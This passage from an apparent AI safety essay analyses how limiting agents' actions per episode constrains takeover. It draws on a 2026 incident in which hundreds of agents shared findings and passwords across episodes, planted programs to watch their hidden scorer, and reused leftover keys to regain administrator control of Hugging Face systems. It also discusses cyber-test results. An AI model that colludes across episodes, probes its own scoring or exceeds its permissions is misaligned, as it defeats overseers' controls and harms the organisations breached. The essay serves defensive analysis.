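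The July agents shared work as well as passwords. When PHASEONE10841 was running low on its allowance, it met a newly started agent with the same task and a far larger allowance, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. A long project thus continued from one episode to the next, although neither agent could have expected to share the other's reward.

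Some agents gathered information that no single agent could have used. Scoring began only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so it could never see how its own scorer worked. Agents that were about to finish left behind small programs to watch the scorer and report to the message board, and one of these programs reported part of the command that started the scorer. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

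Access can also outlast the agents that gained it. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator control without repeating the earlier agents' work. If a developer starts every agent in a fresh sandbox but lets them all share the same storage, later agents can still use what earlier ones left there.

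A limit on each agent's actions therefore works only to the extent that the agents are kept separate. If 1,200 agents with 50 actions each can share findings, it is safer to treat them as one search of 60,000 actions than as 1,200 short tasks. Under the simple model, that search has a 99.8 per cent chance of success. The developer could reduce that chance by isolating the agents, erasing shared storage between runs or limiting the total number of actions across the group.

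### How cheaply agents can now gain access

The simple model set p at 1 in 10,000 only as an illustration. The true value depends on the agent's skill and surroundings, and recent tests show that agents are quickly becoming more skilled.

The AI Security Institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, but succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

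*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the security design of Zero Energy, the institute's harder network, had been reviewed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. Although the sample is small, the model's true failure rate under these conditions is probably below about 22 per cent. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

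The test conditions favoured the model, because the institute had switched off its safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave it a head start. A real company might notice the intrusion and respond, as Hugging Face did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless thinks organisations must reassess how well they could withstand an attack. That seems right, since many companies have no security team watching at night, and an attacker can repeat a $50 attempt many times.

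These results also support a limit on running time. In January 2026, about 999 in 1,000 turns in Claude Code lasted no more than about 45 minutes. A 45-minute limit would have stopped even the fastest Zero Energy attempt after 14 per cent of its running time. The limit would have to apply to the whole group of agents, though, because if one agent could save notes for another to read, seven or eight short runs might do the work of one long one.

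Zero Energy tests whether a model can gain access when that is its task, not how often it would do so during an ordinary task. Even a low rate would matter when a developer runs many agents. For example, if each run had an independent 3 per cent chance of exceeding its permissions, the chance that at least one of 100 runs did so would be about 95 per cent.

### Where the number of actions protects people

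Mallen argued that an agent can't disempower humanity within an episode that contains too few actions, unless agents in different episodes work together. The evidence from 2026 supports the first half of that argument. About 700 agents, working for days with few safeguards, gained wide access to one company and lost that access when the company shut them out. They weren't trying to take over anything larger, so the case can't show how far they might have got. But disempowering humanity would mean overcoming many organisations that were actively resisting, and keeping control afterwards.

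A short episode can make a long plan almost impossible, even for an agent that is very good at every part of it. Suppose a plan needs ten separate openings in a row, and the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the next one with each action. With 50 actions, it finds all ten less than once in 10 billion attempts. With 2,000 actions, it succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and a real takeover wouldn't be a series of equal steps.

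The exception for agents that work together has become much more important. Reward-seekers in separate episodes have little reason to help one another, but the July agents did so on a large scale. In the Redwood Research essay that sets out the argument, Mallen had already warned against taking much comfort from the difficulty of collusion, because the arguments that it is difficult are "very fragile". The Hugging Face attack supports the warning. The number of actions in one episode limits a takeover attempt only if the agent can't leave its work for another agent to continue.

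Limiting episode length gives much less protection against smaller harms. Copying a company's private files takes one request if the agent finds a working password, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal needed about an hour. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face takes longer, but still requires only a tiny fraction of the effort a takeover would. A limit strict enough to prevent such a break-in might also prevent much of the work companies want from long-running agents.

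Mallen's essay mentions that an AI system might seize some power short of a takeover, for example by gaining control of the computers that run its training, and treats this as a way for developers to discover that something is wrong. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the people who investigated the July attack, makes a similar point and calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Such a warning is useful to developers, but the company whose systems the agents break into still suffers the damage.

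The number of actions that counts as safe also changes as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, even with a full-length run, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than five hours to succeed. A developer who sets a time limit by testing one model would have to repeat the test for the next, even if the sandbox, permissions and task stayed the same.
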